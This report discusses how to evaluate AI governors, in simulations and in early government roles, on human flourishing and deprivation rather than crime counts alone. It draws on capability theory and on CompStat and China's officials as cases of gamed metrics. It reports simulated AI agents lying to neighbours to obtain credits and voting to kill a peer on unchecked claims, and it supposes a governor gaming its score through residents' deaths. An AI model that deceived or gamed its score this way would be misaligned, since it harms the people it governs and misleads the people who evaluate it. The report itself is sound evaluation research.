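# How to Score AI Governors on Human Flourishing, Not Order Alone

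## What an AI governor is and what a score of one consists of

An AI governor is an AI system, or a self-governing population of AI agents, that sets rules or allocates resources for a group of people, simulated people or other AI agents. Most exist only in simulations, but since 2025 at least two governments, Albania and the United Arab Emirates, have given AI programs official roles.

Judging how well an AI governor governs requires a score. The easiest to collect is an order metric, a measure of rule-keeping or calm such as the number of crimes, disputes or violations. Order matters to people, but a town can record no thefts because its residents are too weak to steal or too frightened to complain, and an order metric would still give that town a perfect score. It doesn't measure deprivation, which means falling below a stated minimum in something a person needs (food, safety, health,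 a say in decisions), or flourishing, which means life going well in several respects at once.

### Planners, allocators and self-governing populations

A planner sets policy, such as taxes and public spending, for a simulated population. *SimCity* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) simulates an economy with a thousand households, firms, a central bank and a government, and has large language models (the kind of program behind chatbots) play the parts. The government taxes household income in brackets and charges firms value-added tax. It can spend the money on public service buildings, pay households a basic income, or keep the money in reserve. It aims to improve social welfare, which Feng and colleagues measure chiefly by total consumption, total investment, inflation and gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the economy produces). Each household must spend a minimum on essential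 goods, but none of those measures shows whether a particular household can afford them.

Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TaxAI*, built a planner for as many as 10,000 simulated households, following the AI Economist, an earlier tax simulator. Their government can tax income, wealth and consumption. It learns its policy by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and shifts towards whichever ones earn more reward, and the researchers decide what earns reward. If they choose economic growth, the government maximizes

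$$J = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t} \beta^t \, \frac{Y_t - Y_{t-1}}{Y_{t-1}}$$

Here $Y_t$ is the economy's output in period $t$, the fraction is that period's growth rate, $\beta$ is a discount factor that makes later periods count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over chance events. A household affects this sum only through the work and savings it contributes to output. The researchers can also set the government to pursue equity, social welfare or a mixture of goals. Changing the goal leaves the government's powers the same, but it may learn a quite different policy.

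An allocator hands out something scarce, such as hospital beds, housing or public contracts. It usually works within rules that someone else wrote, and its mistakes harm the people it turns away, who can be identified. An evaluator who looks only at the people served will miss most of the harm it can do.

In the remaining arrangement, a population of AI agents makes and enforces its own rules, as in the Emergence World experiment described in the next section. Because the governed are also AI agents, whoever builds the score has to decide whether they count for their own sake or only as stand-ins for people. A hungry agent in a simulated town may be a warning about what would happen to humans under similar rules, or it may be only a low number in a database. The rest of this report mostly treats such agents as stand-ins.

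### Public roles given to AI

The best-known real case is Diella, which Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named a minister in September 2025. Its job was public procurement, buying goods and works with public money, where corruption had long been a problem. According to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*, Rama said procurement decisions would gradually pass to Diella and that this would remove opportunities for bribery. That would have made Diella an allocator with a great deal of power.

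Diella's appointment had a weak legal basis from the start. Manila Bulletin's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025) reported that the presidential decree made Rama responsible for Diella's "creation and functioning". Albania's constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person, as Vox News' *What happens to responsibility when power has no human face?* noted, citing the German broadcaster DW. DW also found no evidence that Diella had a real decision-making role. Besmir Semanaj, an information technology specialist it interviewed, called Diella "just a chatbot". At the time, Diella greeted users of the government's online services portal and gave them simple answers.

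By late 2026 the promised transfer of decisions had not happened. In mid-November the government presented a new model of centralized procurement. Kalemi's (2026) report for Albania's public broadcaster, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, credited "Minister Diella" with the presentation. In the government's account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama described a virtual file on every business, which Diella would fill from more than 40 public registers. Diella would also oversee the drafting of technical specifications, calculation of spending limits and evaluation of bids. But Rama said that work on this system was ready to begin, not that it was finished, and according to the same account humans will still make the decisions. The agency that developed Diella is also under investigation over an alleged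 scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Any serious evaluation of an AI governor would also have to cover the people who build and maintain it.

The United Arab Emirates has set a much broader goal. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that within two years half of the government's sectors, services and processes would run through agentic AI. Agentic systems carry out tasks and coordinate several steps without waiting for a prompt at each one. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that in late November the cabinet approved a strategy for meeting the goal, along with FedAI, a shared platform that gives government bodies access to AI models and tools.

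The country's two main uses of AI so far give it different amounts of power. The cabinet approved the first, the Cabinet AI Adviser, in September. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) describes 32 AI assistants that analyze policies and legislation, estimate their effects, make recommendations and follow up on whether ministries carry out decisions. Ministers still make the decisions. The second is a group of agents that do administrative work. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) lists the first four, launched in May, as procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. It also describes an "Agent Control Tower" that both AI systems and human reviewers audit.

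A tax-auditing agent could affect a firm or a family directly, but neither Gokulan nor Faisal names a decision that an agent may make without an official's approval. ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) attributes the official line, "Human leads, AI enables", to Huda Al Hashimi, one of the officials involved. So neither country has yet clearly given an AI system the authority to govern, and for now the evidence on how AI governors behave comes mostly from simulations.

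The Emirati strategy already contains a kind of score. Gokulan lists its targets: train 80,000 federal employees in AI, cut the time government operations take by at least half, improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90 per cent, and keep at least 90 per cent of the AI systems inside secure government infrastructure. These targets measure how well the administration runs, so a benefits office could meet them all and still refuse the same needy applicants.

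### The five parts of a score

Anyone who scores a governor has to decide whose lives count, which indicators represent how those lives are going, how to put the indicators on a common scale, how to combine them, and what to use the result for. Using only a crime count settles all of these by default. It includes people only as offenders or victims, and because it is a single indicator, it needs no common scale or method of combining.

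**Whose lives count.** A score should cover everyone under the governor's authority, but the data often cover fewer people. In TaxAI, the government program receives the wage rate and the average wealth, income and productivity of two groups, the richest tenth of households and the poorest half. Mi and colleagues chose these averages to keep the program's input manageable. The averages leave out the 40 per cent of households in between, and the average for the poorest half does not show whether any household is destitute. A score calculated from the same data would have the same gaps.

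An indicator is a measured quantity that stands in for something of value, as calories eaten per day might stand in for being well fed. Choosing indicators requires at least a provisional view of what makes a life go well, and three such views dominate the debate.

- On the capability account, a life goes well to the extent that a person has real opportunities to do and be things worth doing and being, such as being healthy or taking part in politics. The opportunity counts whether or not the person takes it, so someone who fasts by choice is better off than someone who eats just as little because there is no food.
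- On subjective well-being accounts, a life goes well to the extent that the person living it rates it highly or feels good while living it. The person concerned is the authority, and the way to find out is to ask.
- On objective-list accounts, certain things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. Defenders of this view disagree about what belongs on the list.

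A famine is bad on all three accounts, but they differ on cases like a cheerful prisoner, who does well by subjective report and badly on the capability account. AI governors might produce many such cases, since a system that controls what people see and expect can raise their reported contentment without improving much else.

**A common scale.** Al Amir reports that when the Emirati cabinet reviewed its digital services, it looked at 308 million transactions and a satisfaction rate of 92 per cent. Nobody can add those two numbers together. The usual remedy is to pick goalposts, the lowest and highest values that an indicator will recognize, and compute

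$$\text{scaled value} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

If the goalposts for bread are zero and four loaves a week, a person with two loaves scores 0.5. Moving the upper goalpost to eight lowers that person's score to 0.25, so the score depends on the goalposts as well as the data.

**Combining.** There are two separate jobs here, combining indicators and combining people.

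Indicators can be reported side by side in a dashboard or combined into a single number, called a composite index. Rama used both in the November presentation. His dashboard figures showed that directly negotiated contracts with no prior notice had fallen from 31 per cent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent, that 23 per cent of contracts drew a single bid, compared with 32.3 per cent in the European Union, and that small and medium-sized firms won 93 per cent of contracts. The single number was 81 out of 100, the average mark that Albania's procurement system received from SIGMA, a European program that assesses public administration. Even the dashboard, which is more informative, covers only how contracts were awarded and to whom, so it would not show whether a contract was for a road that nobody needed.

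The tool for scoring how people are doing is a social welfare function, a formula that takes each person's well-being and returns one number for ranking whole situations. One such function adds up everyone's well-being, and another uses only the well-being of the worst-off person. Feng and colleagues use the term "social welfare" more loosely in SimCity, because GDP and inflation describe the economy as a whole and aren't calculated from any individual's well-being.

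Evaluators often add a measure of inequality, most commonly the Gini coefficient. It runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, towards 1, when one person in a large group has everything. For $n$ people with amounts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and mean $\bar{x}$, the formula is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2 n^2 \bar{x}}$$

If four people have 1, 2, 3 and 4 loaves of bread a week, the gaps between the six pairs are 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 1, which add up to 10. The formula counts each pair in both directions, so the numerator is 20. The mean is 2.5, so the denominator is 2 × 16 × 2.5 = 80, and the Gini coefficient is 20/80 = 0.25.

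The table sets this town beside three others and assumes that a person needs two loaves a week.

| Town | Loaves per person | Total | Smallest share | Gini | People below two loaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 | 3 |
| D | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

A and C tie for first by total, although three people in C have nothing to eat. B ranks first by smallest share. The Gini coefficient measures only how evenly the food is shared, so it is the same for B and D even though everyone in D is going hungry. If the hungriest person in A dies and drops out of the data, every column except the total improves. The smallest share rises to 2, the Gini coefficient falls to about 0.15, and nobody is below the minimum any more.

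**What the score is for.** A researcher may use a score just to describe a simulation, a ministry may use it to choose between two systems, and a developer may train a system on it, as Mi and colleagues do when they reward their government for growth. These uses differ in optimization pressure, which is how strongly a system is selected or trained to raise the score. A rough indicator can be useful under light pressure, but under heavy pressure a system tends to find whatever raises the number, including things its designers never considered. In TaxAI, for example, Mi and colleagues trained households to maximize their own utility, and the households learned to avoid taxes. A governor trained on a score might exploit it in much the same way, for instance by raising it through something like Town A's death.

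Anyone who wants to score an AI governor therefore needs to know what to measure besides order so that a high score means people are living well. They also need to know whether a high score will still mean that after developers have trained a system to raise it.

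## How a society can look orderly while its members go without

A simulation provides the clearest evidence so far that a society governed by AI can be orderly while its members fare badly. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five small simulated towns that the New York company Emergence AI filled with AI agents and left to govern themselves. One town recorded only two crimes, but all its residents died within a week.

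### Five towns with the same rules

Each town had ten agents with the same ten jobs, including scientist, explorer, conflict mediator and resource strategist. The towns had the same map, starting resources and rules, and each run was to last 15 days. Only the language model behind the agents differed. Four towns used one model each: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The fifth, the Mixed world, used all four.

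No agent ruled the others. Any agent at the town hall could propose a measure, which passed if 70 per cent of the agents supported it. An administrator program then carried it out. A measure could change the constitution, redistribute money or delete a resident.

Each resident had an energy level between 0 and 100 that fell constantly, and died if it reached zero. To recharge, residents had to go home and pay in ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Everyone began with three credits. To earn more, residents described their recent achievements at regular grant meetings, and their neighbours voted on who deserved the money. Residents could also ask for a gift or steal.

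The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the agents had tools for all three. Each agent needed "influence" as well as energy. The prompt listed punching and intimidating people among the ways to raise influence, but also included a warning that physical violence was criminal. The conflict mediator's job description included manufacturing conflict. The crime counts therefore partly reflect how the researchers set up the towns, although the set-up can't explain the differences between towns.

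| Town | Crimes | Survivors (of 10) | Votes cast (proposals) | Votes in favour | Frauds confirmed in the credit ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 10 | 332 (58) | 98% | 18 |
| Gemini | 683 | 10 | 161 (26) | 73% | 3 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 178 (59) | 63% | 7 |
| Grok | 183 | 0, after about 4 days | 35 (10) | 80% | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within 7 days | 0 (2) | none cast | 0 |

The crime figures come from Emergence AI's own announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the fraud figures from Akkil and colleagues. The full set of votes comes from *Five Worlds, Five Fates* (Tyl, 2026), a blog post that reproduces the company's charts. Akkil and colleagues describe approval in the Mixed world as close to their 55 per cent threshold for gridlock, which fits poorly with the 63 per cent figure.

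Emergence AI also counts 352 crimes in the Mixed world, while Akkil and colleagues count 237. Their breakdown by agent adds up to 237, so the gap isn't an arithmetic error. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since Tyl lists intimidation as a crime, whereas Akkil and colleagues define crimes as only successful punches, thefts and arson. The definitions can't explain all of it, because the 237 includes at least one act of intimidation. The table uses 352 because that figure comes from the same chart as those for the other towns. The 237 count is better for working out who committed the crimes, because only that count is broken down by agent.

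Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes. Grok agents broke rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town, but in 0.4 per cent in the Mixed world. A Claude agent called Kade had a clean record in the all-Claude town. In the Mixed world, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on its neighbours' conduct. An evaluator who scores a governor by its crime count is therefore also scoring the population it happened to govern.

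Emergence AI reports that the agents in the GPT-5-mini town failed to take the actions that would have kept them alive. They made two proposals, voted on neither and published 12 posts. Everyone in the Gemini town survived, although crime was still rising when the run ended.

The Claude town looks best, with no crimes and no deaths, but its voting record needs scrutiny. Of 332 votes, 98 per cent were in favour and only about seven were against, although the prompt had told every agent not to "simply vote 'for' everything". The voting rules may explain part of this. A proposer's support counted automatically, so a measure passed as soon as six other agents voted for it, and anyone who would have opposed it later had no need to vote. But the other towns had the same rule and recorded far more dissent.

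The other is the 18 frauds. In a typical one, an agent told its neighbours that it had no credits and would soon shut down, and asked them for one, while the ledger showed that it still had credits to spend. A lie told to five neighbours counts as five frauds. Akkil and colleagues trace all 29 messages that their software flagged in the Claude town to about six episodes. The 29 include the 18 frauds and 11 messages from openly declared experiments in deception. These few episodes still matter because the town's crime statistics show nothing at all.

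### The eleven indicators

Akkil and colleagues used an eleven-part scorecard, the Agent World Indicators, rather than crime alone. Four of the parts are survivors, crimes, votes and soft violations (mostly deception). Six more appear below, with the economic indicator split into its two measures.

| Measure | Claude | Gemini | Mixed | Grok | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings visited by at least three residents | 88% | 94% | 100% | 65% | 24% |
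| Standard tools used by at least three residents | 73% | 77% | 82% | 56% | 21% |
| Blog and billboard posts | 249 | 281 | 360 | 18 | 12 |
| Gini coefficient of credits (survivors only) | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.59 | – | – |
| Credits given away per resident per day | 0.81 | 1.40 | 4.44 | – | – |
| Articles added to the constitution | 32 | 12 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| New tools registered | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The remaining indicator covers relationships. Agents could label one another as collaborator, rival, best friend and so on. The Gemini agents declared 43 of the 90 possible links, while the GPT-5-mini agents declared about one.

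These indicators give a much fuller picture than a crime count, and they would have revealed trouble in the GPT-5-mini town. But most of them measure activity. The Mixed world ranks first for buildings, tools, posts and gifts, yet seven of its ten residents died. An evaluator who measured general activity instead of order would have missed those deaths too.

Akkil and colleagues also give healthy values for several indicators. For votes, they treat 55 to 85 per cent in favour as healthy, anything lower as gridlock and anything higher as a rubber stamp. They set this band themselves, reasoning sensibly that a society needs enough agreement to act and enough disagreement to show that people are thinking, but they offer no evidence that towns inside it do better. In this experiment, the Grok town was inside the band at 80 per cent and died out in about four days, while the Claude town was outside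 it and lost nobody.

The eleven indicators also leave out the agents' need levels, which the simulation already had. At every turn, each agent's prompt listed four needs on a scale from 0 to 100: knowledge, self-care, energy and influence. The Claude and Gemini towns both score ten out of ten for survival, and would do so whether their residents spent the fortnight with energy near 90 or near 5.

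### How much weight the results can bear

Emergence AI ran each configuration several times and published figures from one representative run. Akkil and colleagues say the broad outcome of each town was consistent between runs but the numbers varied, so readers can probably rely on the gap between 2 crimes and 683, but not on the gap between 3 frauds and 7. To limit the cost of a long run, they also chose cheaper models over each company's best, and they warn against reading the results as a ranking.

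A more important limit for scoring AI governors is that the citizens were AI agents who governed themselves, so the experiment can't show how any of these models would treat human beings under its authority. A resident that forgets to recharge isn't failing at its job the way a planner that let ten people starve would be. The simulation does give direct evidence about measurement, because it produced a population with almost no recorded crime and no survivors, and an evaluator can check which indicators would have detected the deaths.

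Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* also points out that Emergence AI sells the "formally verified safety architectures" it concludes autonomous agents need. This calls for caution about the company's recommendation but gives no particular reason to doubt the counts.

### What the newspapers reported

Most of the press treated the experiment as a story about crime. The headline of Angelo's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (2026) called Claude "the safest" and mentioned Grok's crimes and extinction, while the GPT-5-mini deaths appear near the end of the article. Desmarais's *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds* reported the deaths and presented Claude's town as the strongest outcome, without mentioning its near-unanimous votes. The OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term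 Simulation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, lists arson, theft, violence and self-deletion in its summary. These are all things that agents did, so a town that starved because its agents did nothing doesn't fit easily into such a list.

Gizmodo suggested that the GPT-5-mini town may have had so few crimes because everyone had died, and Riethmüller made the same connection in *Research simulation*. Riethmüller also suggested that the Claude town voted as it did either because its laws were all sensible or because it resembled East Germany, where nobody could go against the majority view.

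The coverage made the most mistakes with the voting figures. Angelo treated all 332 votes as votes in favour. Gizmodo read the 98 per cent as the share of proposals that passed, and Riethmüller credited the GPT-5-mini town with two laws when it had only two proposals and no votes. All three also wrote that the models governed or ruled the towns, which suggests that a single AI was in charge of each population, but no town had such a ruler. These are small errors, but a reader who relied on the coverage would be left with a ranking of AI rulers that puts Claude first because nobody in its town committed a crime.

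### How deprivation escapes a count of crimes

Most simply, a society can look orderly because its dead and passive members break no rules. Emergence AI's crime totals are cumulative, so a town's total stops rising when its residents die. The Grok town, with 183 crimes, looks nearly four times as orderly as the Gemini town, with 683, almost entirely because its residents died sooner. The Grok figure covers at most ten residents for about four days and the Gemini figure covers ten for 15 days, so both work out to roughly 4.6 crimes per resident per day.

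Something similar may have happened in the Mixed world, where crime rose steeply and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that crime had reached saturation or that the agents had begun to restrain themselves. Emergence AI dates the levelling off to when seven of the ten agents died, and those deaths are probably a better explanation.

Even the researchers mislabeled the GPT-5-mini town. They called it "dysfunction without governance", a category that by their definition requires low violations and an intact population. Their collapse category, for towns that lose more than half their residents, would have fitted. But they describe collapse as typically coming with a sharp rise in violations, and a town that dies out with few violations doesn't fit that pattern.

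**Harms that are not crimes.** A crime count covers only what the rules forbid, and under many governments the worst things that happen to people are legal. On its first day, the Claude town passed an "Inaction Tax", which redistributed credits from stagnant residents, and residents use credits to buy energy. The crime count rises if a neighbour steals a resident's credits but not if the town votes to take them, and the vote improves the figures for political participation. Nobody in the Claude town died of the tax, and it may have been good policy, but a crime count could not have shown whether it helped or harmed residents.

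Killing could also be legal. Agents died either by running out of energy or by a vote to remove them, and a removal was counted as a death and as governance, but never as violence. The company began a second season of the experiment on 29 June. According to JDN's *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026), an interview with the company's chief executive, it added three more families of models and staged shocks to see how the agents would react. 华尔街见闻's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, a Chinese news report that credits Bloomberg, describes a scenario in which agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it, and voted to "kill" one of their number. That vote would not count as a crime under the first season's definition.

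In 1994, New York City's police department introduced CompStat, under which senior officers tracked crime figures by precinct and questioned local commanders about them at regular meetings. Police also came to rely heavily on stopping people in the street. They recorded about 685,000 stops in 2011, and nearly nine in ten led to neither an arrest nor a summons. A stop can frighten and humiliate the person stopped, and in 2013 a federal court found that the city's practice violated the constitution. Yet the stops did not raise the crime rate, and any deterrent effect would have lowered it.

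In Emergence World, the software logged every punch, so an agent couldn't hide one by keeping the victim quiet. Governments in human societies mostly learn about crime from reports, and officials whose superiors judge them by crime figures have a reason to discourage reporting.

John Eterno, a former New York police captain, and the criminologist Eli Silverman studied this under CompStat. In their survey of retired senior officers, discussed in *The Crime Numbers Game* (2012), more than a hundred said that pressure to reduce crime had led to unethical changes to crime reports. Some described colleagues looking up stolen goods online to find a lower price. Theft of property worth more than $1,000 was a felony that appeared in the headline figures, and theft below that usually was not. Valuing a stolen $1,100 camera at $950 could therefore remove a serious crime from the figures, although the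 victim's loss was the same. Others described commanders going to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file a complaint.

Crime in New York fell while the police figures were being manipulated. The criminologist Franklin Zimring, in *The City That Became Safe* (2011), compared those figures with records that the police didn't control, such as health department counts of homicides and insurance claims for stolen cars, and found that the decline was real and very large. Nobody could have worked out from the police figures alone how much of the reported fall was real. Zimring could estimate it only because other institutions had kept their own counts.

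China's system of targets for local officials put much more weight on order. The political scientist Maria Edin described it in a 2003 article in *The China Quarterly*. Higher authorities gave township leaders soft targets, hard targets, and a few targets with "veto power". An official who missed a veto target could lose credit for everything else that year, however well the local economy had done. Social order and birth control were commonly veto targets.

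China's government treated the number of people who travelled to Beijing to petition about local abuses as a sign of disorder. Petitioning is legal and the state has offices to receive petitions, but many petitions from one area counted against its leaders. Some local governments sent men to the capital to intercept petitioners and take them home. In 2009 Human Rights Watch published interviews with people these men had held in unofficial detention centres, known as black jails. The central petitions office reportedly stopped ranking areas by petition numbers in 2013.

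The Chinese case is worse than the New York one because the score led officials to create deprivation as well as conceal it, a difference that matters in score design. A precinct commander who understated the value of a camera left the victim about as badly off as before. An official who locked up a petitioner took away that person's freedom without resolving the grievance, and the official record improved.

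Very high agreement can mean that a policy is good, that people don't care, or that they are afraid to object. Nothing suggests that anyone in the Claude town punished opponents, so Riethmüller's comparison with East Germany is probably unfair. The residents more likely agreed because copies of one model tend to see things the same way and to be agreeable. Such agreement can still be dangerous. In the second season, nobody who voted for the killing had checked the story behind it, and a resident in the habit of objecting might have checked it.

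The vote count alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, but the agents' private diaries, which the software logged, might be. If agents regularly criticized a measure in their diaries and then voted for it, the agreement at the town hall was partly for show. With human citizens, an anonymous survey could serve the same purpose, as could checking what happened to the last few people who voted no.

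### The case for scoring order anyway

There are still good arguments for measuring order, and they do not depend on valuing obedience.

The oldest argument for order is that people need it before they can have much else. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that where nobody is safe there is "no place for industry, because the fruit thereof is uncertain". People won't plant a field if a stranger may harvest it. The philosopher Bernard Williams made a modern version of the argument in essays published in 2005. He called securing order, safety and trust the first question of politics, because a society must answer it before it can take up the others.

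In the Grok town, violence most likely led to extinction through theft and disruption, which left residents hungry. An agent could die only by running out of energy or by a vote, and a resident without credits couldn't recharge. One theft took all of the victim's credits, up to a maximum of ten. The Gemini town had 683 crimes and no deaths, but it tells us little about how much disorder human beings can survive. A fire there lasted four hours and then the building was usable again, whereas people in a real town with that much arson would fare worse.

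A second argument is that order is easier to verify. To count crimes, Akkil and colleagues only had to look up which tools the agents had successfully used. Counting deception was much harder. They had a language model read all 70,489 actions in the five towns and flag suspicious ones, then checked the flags against the towns' records. Only 12 of 28 deception flags held up in the Mixed world, and 5 of 16 in the Gemini town. The model had flagged agents for fabrication when they truthfully reported that somebody had robbed them or set a fire. Nine of the Mixed flags were impossible to settle. Whether somebody's life has meaning is less concrete than whether they deceived someone, so a judgement about it would be harder still to check, and a governor under pressure to raise its score would have more room to argue.

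Finally, scoring order may be less paternalistic, meaning less inclined to override people's own views about how to live. A rule against arson leaves residents free to do almost anything else. A town scores higher on Emergence World's other indicators when residents visit buildings, write blog posts, declare friendships and amend the constitution, so a resident who wanted to stay at home and tend a garden would lower most of those scores. The town's founding constitution similarly stated that "Expression is mandatory". A governor trained to raise those scores would have a reason to pester that resident, unlike one trained only to prevent crime.

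I think the first argument is right as far as it goes, and it goes less far than its defenders sometimes suppose.

If order matters because other goods depend on it, a society needs enough order for those goods to appear, and more may add nothing. A governor that locked up every resident would have very little crime. Williams held that a state which terrorizes part of its population has become an instance of the problem that politics exists to solve. The argument therefore supports requiring a governor to meet a minimum level of order, regardless of the rest of its score, but it doesn't support rewarding a governor for pushing crime from very low to zero.

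Even a minimum standard for order needs care. China's veto targets were close to being one, and officials who stood to lose everything over a single figure went to great lengths to protect it. An evaluator who sets such a standard should get the data from someone other than the governor, as Zimring did with the insurers, and should count obstructed complaints as failures in themselves.

Ease of verification is a sound reason to score order, but it is also a reason to score the plainer kinds of deprivation. A death is at least as easy to confirm as a punch. Emergence World stored residents' energy levels as numbers in the same database as the crimes, so counting how many residents fell below 20 each day would have required no language model and no judgement about the good life. In human societies, food intake, child mortality and access to clean water are harder to measure than those energy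 levels, but statisticians have long experience measuring them.

Scoring governors on flourishing need not be paternalistic. The political theorist Judith Shklar argued in "The Liberalism of Fear" (1989) that people who disagree about the best life can still agree on what to avoid, and she put cruelty first, especially cruelty by governments. That is a modest basis for a score, and it doesn't require anyone to live a particular way. A crime count leaves out most of what Shklar feared, because a government's own cruelty is often lawful. A governor scored on order can also be intrusive, as New York's was when police stopped people in 2011 to reduce crime.

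Counting how many people go hungry, die or are silenced, as well as how many crimes occur, would have revealed the problems in the GPT-5-mini town. It would also require very little agreement about what makes a life good. These counts still would not distinguish fasting from starving, because that depends on whether the person could have eaten.

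## Measuring what people are able to do and be

Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher, built a theory of well-being on the difference between what people actually are or do, which he calls functionings, and what they have a real opportunity to be or do, which he calls capabilities. A woman on a religious fast and a woman in a famine share the functioning of being underfed, but only the woman on the fast has a real opportunity to eat. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach*, Sen introduced the idea in a 1979 lecture, and the United Nations Development Programme has since used it as a broader alternative to GDP per head.

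The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* stresses that a real opportunity is more than a legal permission. A resident may have a legal right to speak at the town hall but still be unable to, because no bus goes there or because the last person who complained lost her job.

### Why resources and satisfaction are poor substitutes

Resources are easier to measure than capabilities, since a governor's own records usually show how many loaves it handed out. But people differ in what they can do with the same resources. Sen's example is a bicycle, which provides transport for most people but not for a person without legs. Writers on capability call the causes of these differences conversion factors, such as a person's body, the local climate and diseases, public services, and relations between classes.

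In the earlier comparison of four towns, everyone in Town B had two loaves a week and met the minimum. But a resident with intestinal parasites needs more food than the others and may be malnourished even though the town's Gini coefficient is zero. An evaluator should therefore measure nourishment rather than rations where possible.

Another shortcut is to ask people whether they are satisfied. Sen objects that people lower their hopes to match what they can expect to get, forming what philosophers call adaptive preferences. His *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) discusses a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, compared with about one widow in forty. Widows in Bengal generally got less food and medical care than men, so they are unlikely to have been so much healthier. More likely, many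 had come to think of their ailments as normal. Sen wrote that such deprivations are "suppressed and muffled in the scale of utilities" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Residents who have never had a say in decisions may stop wanting one, and a governor scored on satisfaction could benefit from that without deceiving anyone.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, in "Disability and Adaptive Preference" (2009), objected to using this argument to dismiss disabled people who say their lives go well. Someone who learns to enjoy a different life isn't necessarily mistaken about how well it is going. Sen also counts being happy as one valuable functioning among several. Still, if satisfaction can stay high while people go without food or freedom, a score needs some measure of food and freedom that doesn't depend on people's expectations.

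### The dispute over the list

Somebody has to decide which capabilities go into the score. Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher who developed the approach alongside Sen, lists ten. She argues that national constitutions should guarantee everyone a threshold level of each.

| Capability | What a person is able to do |
|---|---|
| Life | Live to a normal old age |
| Bodily health | Be healthy, well fed and sheltered |
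| Bodily integrity | Move freely, be safe from assault, make choices about sex and reproduction |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Get an education; think, create and worship freely |
| Emotions | Love, grieve and be angry without constant fear |
| Practical reason | Form a view of a good life and plan by it |
| Affiliation | Live with others and have their respect as an equal |
| Other species | Live in contact with animals and nature |
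| Play | Laugh and enjoy recreation |
| Control over one's environment | Take part in politics, own property, seek work on equal terms |

A crime count covers safety from assault, some of what concerns property, and little else in the table.

Nussbaum finds items for the list largely by looking at lives that have gone wrong. Nussbaum (2014) explains that the case for protecting women's bodily integrity comes partly from seeing what sexual violence does to them, and the case for education partly from Adam Smith's account of how people suffer without it. In "Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements" (2003), she also argues against leaving the list open. Some freedoms are trivial and others, like an industry's freedom to pollute, are harmful, so a promise to expand freedom in general doesn't commit a government to anything specific.

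Sen refuses to fix a list of capabilities. He argues that a philosopher who writes one in advance leaves no room for democracy or for the values people may come to hold. In his view, theorists can offer arguments, but the people concerned should decide through public discussion. He accepts that people will agree fairly easily on a few basic capabilities, including minimally adequate health, nutrition, education and shelter. He expects people who disagree about the exact weight of each capability to agree at least on a range.

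Critics call capability lists paternalistic because an expert tells everyone else what a good life contains. Nussbaum's main answer is that the list guarantees opportunities and leaves people free not to use them. Someone with enough food may fast, and someone with a vote may stay at home on election day. If the gardener stayed at home, most of Emergence World's indicators would fall, but a capability score would not, as long as going out was a real option.

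That answers most of the charge, but guarantees cost money, and a resident with no interest in nature still helps pay for the park. Sen's procedure has the same problem. Jansson (2015), in *Sen’s Perfectionist ‘Reason To Value’*, argues that Sen treats public deliberation as valuable before anyone has deliberated about its value, which is itself a view about how people should live.

The charge is stronger when scores depend on available data. Most statistics record functionings, meaning what people actually do and are, so a designer who wants to measure the capability to participate in politics may end up scoring turnout. A governor trained on turnout would be rewarded for making voting compulsory.

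Baujard and Gilardone (2015), in *Sen is not a capability theorist*, object to the standard reading that Sen merely replaced utility with capability as the thing to measure. If they are right, a governor that had perfect data on everyone's capabilities and maximized the total without consulting anyone would still miss much of what Sen argued for.

A working score should probably combine a fixed set of basic capabilities, the few on which Nussbaum and Sen agree, with others that the governed population chooses. The ability to avoid starvation belongs in the fixed set because it shouldn't have to wait for a public consultation, while contact with other species can probably be left to one.

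### Opportunities that nobody takes

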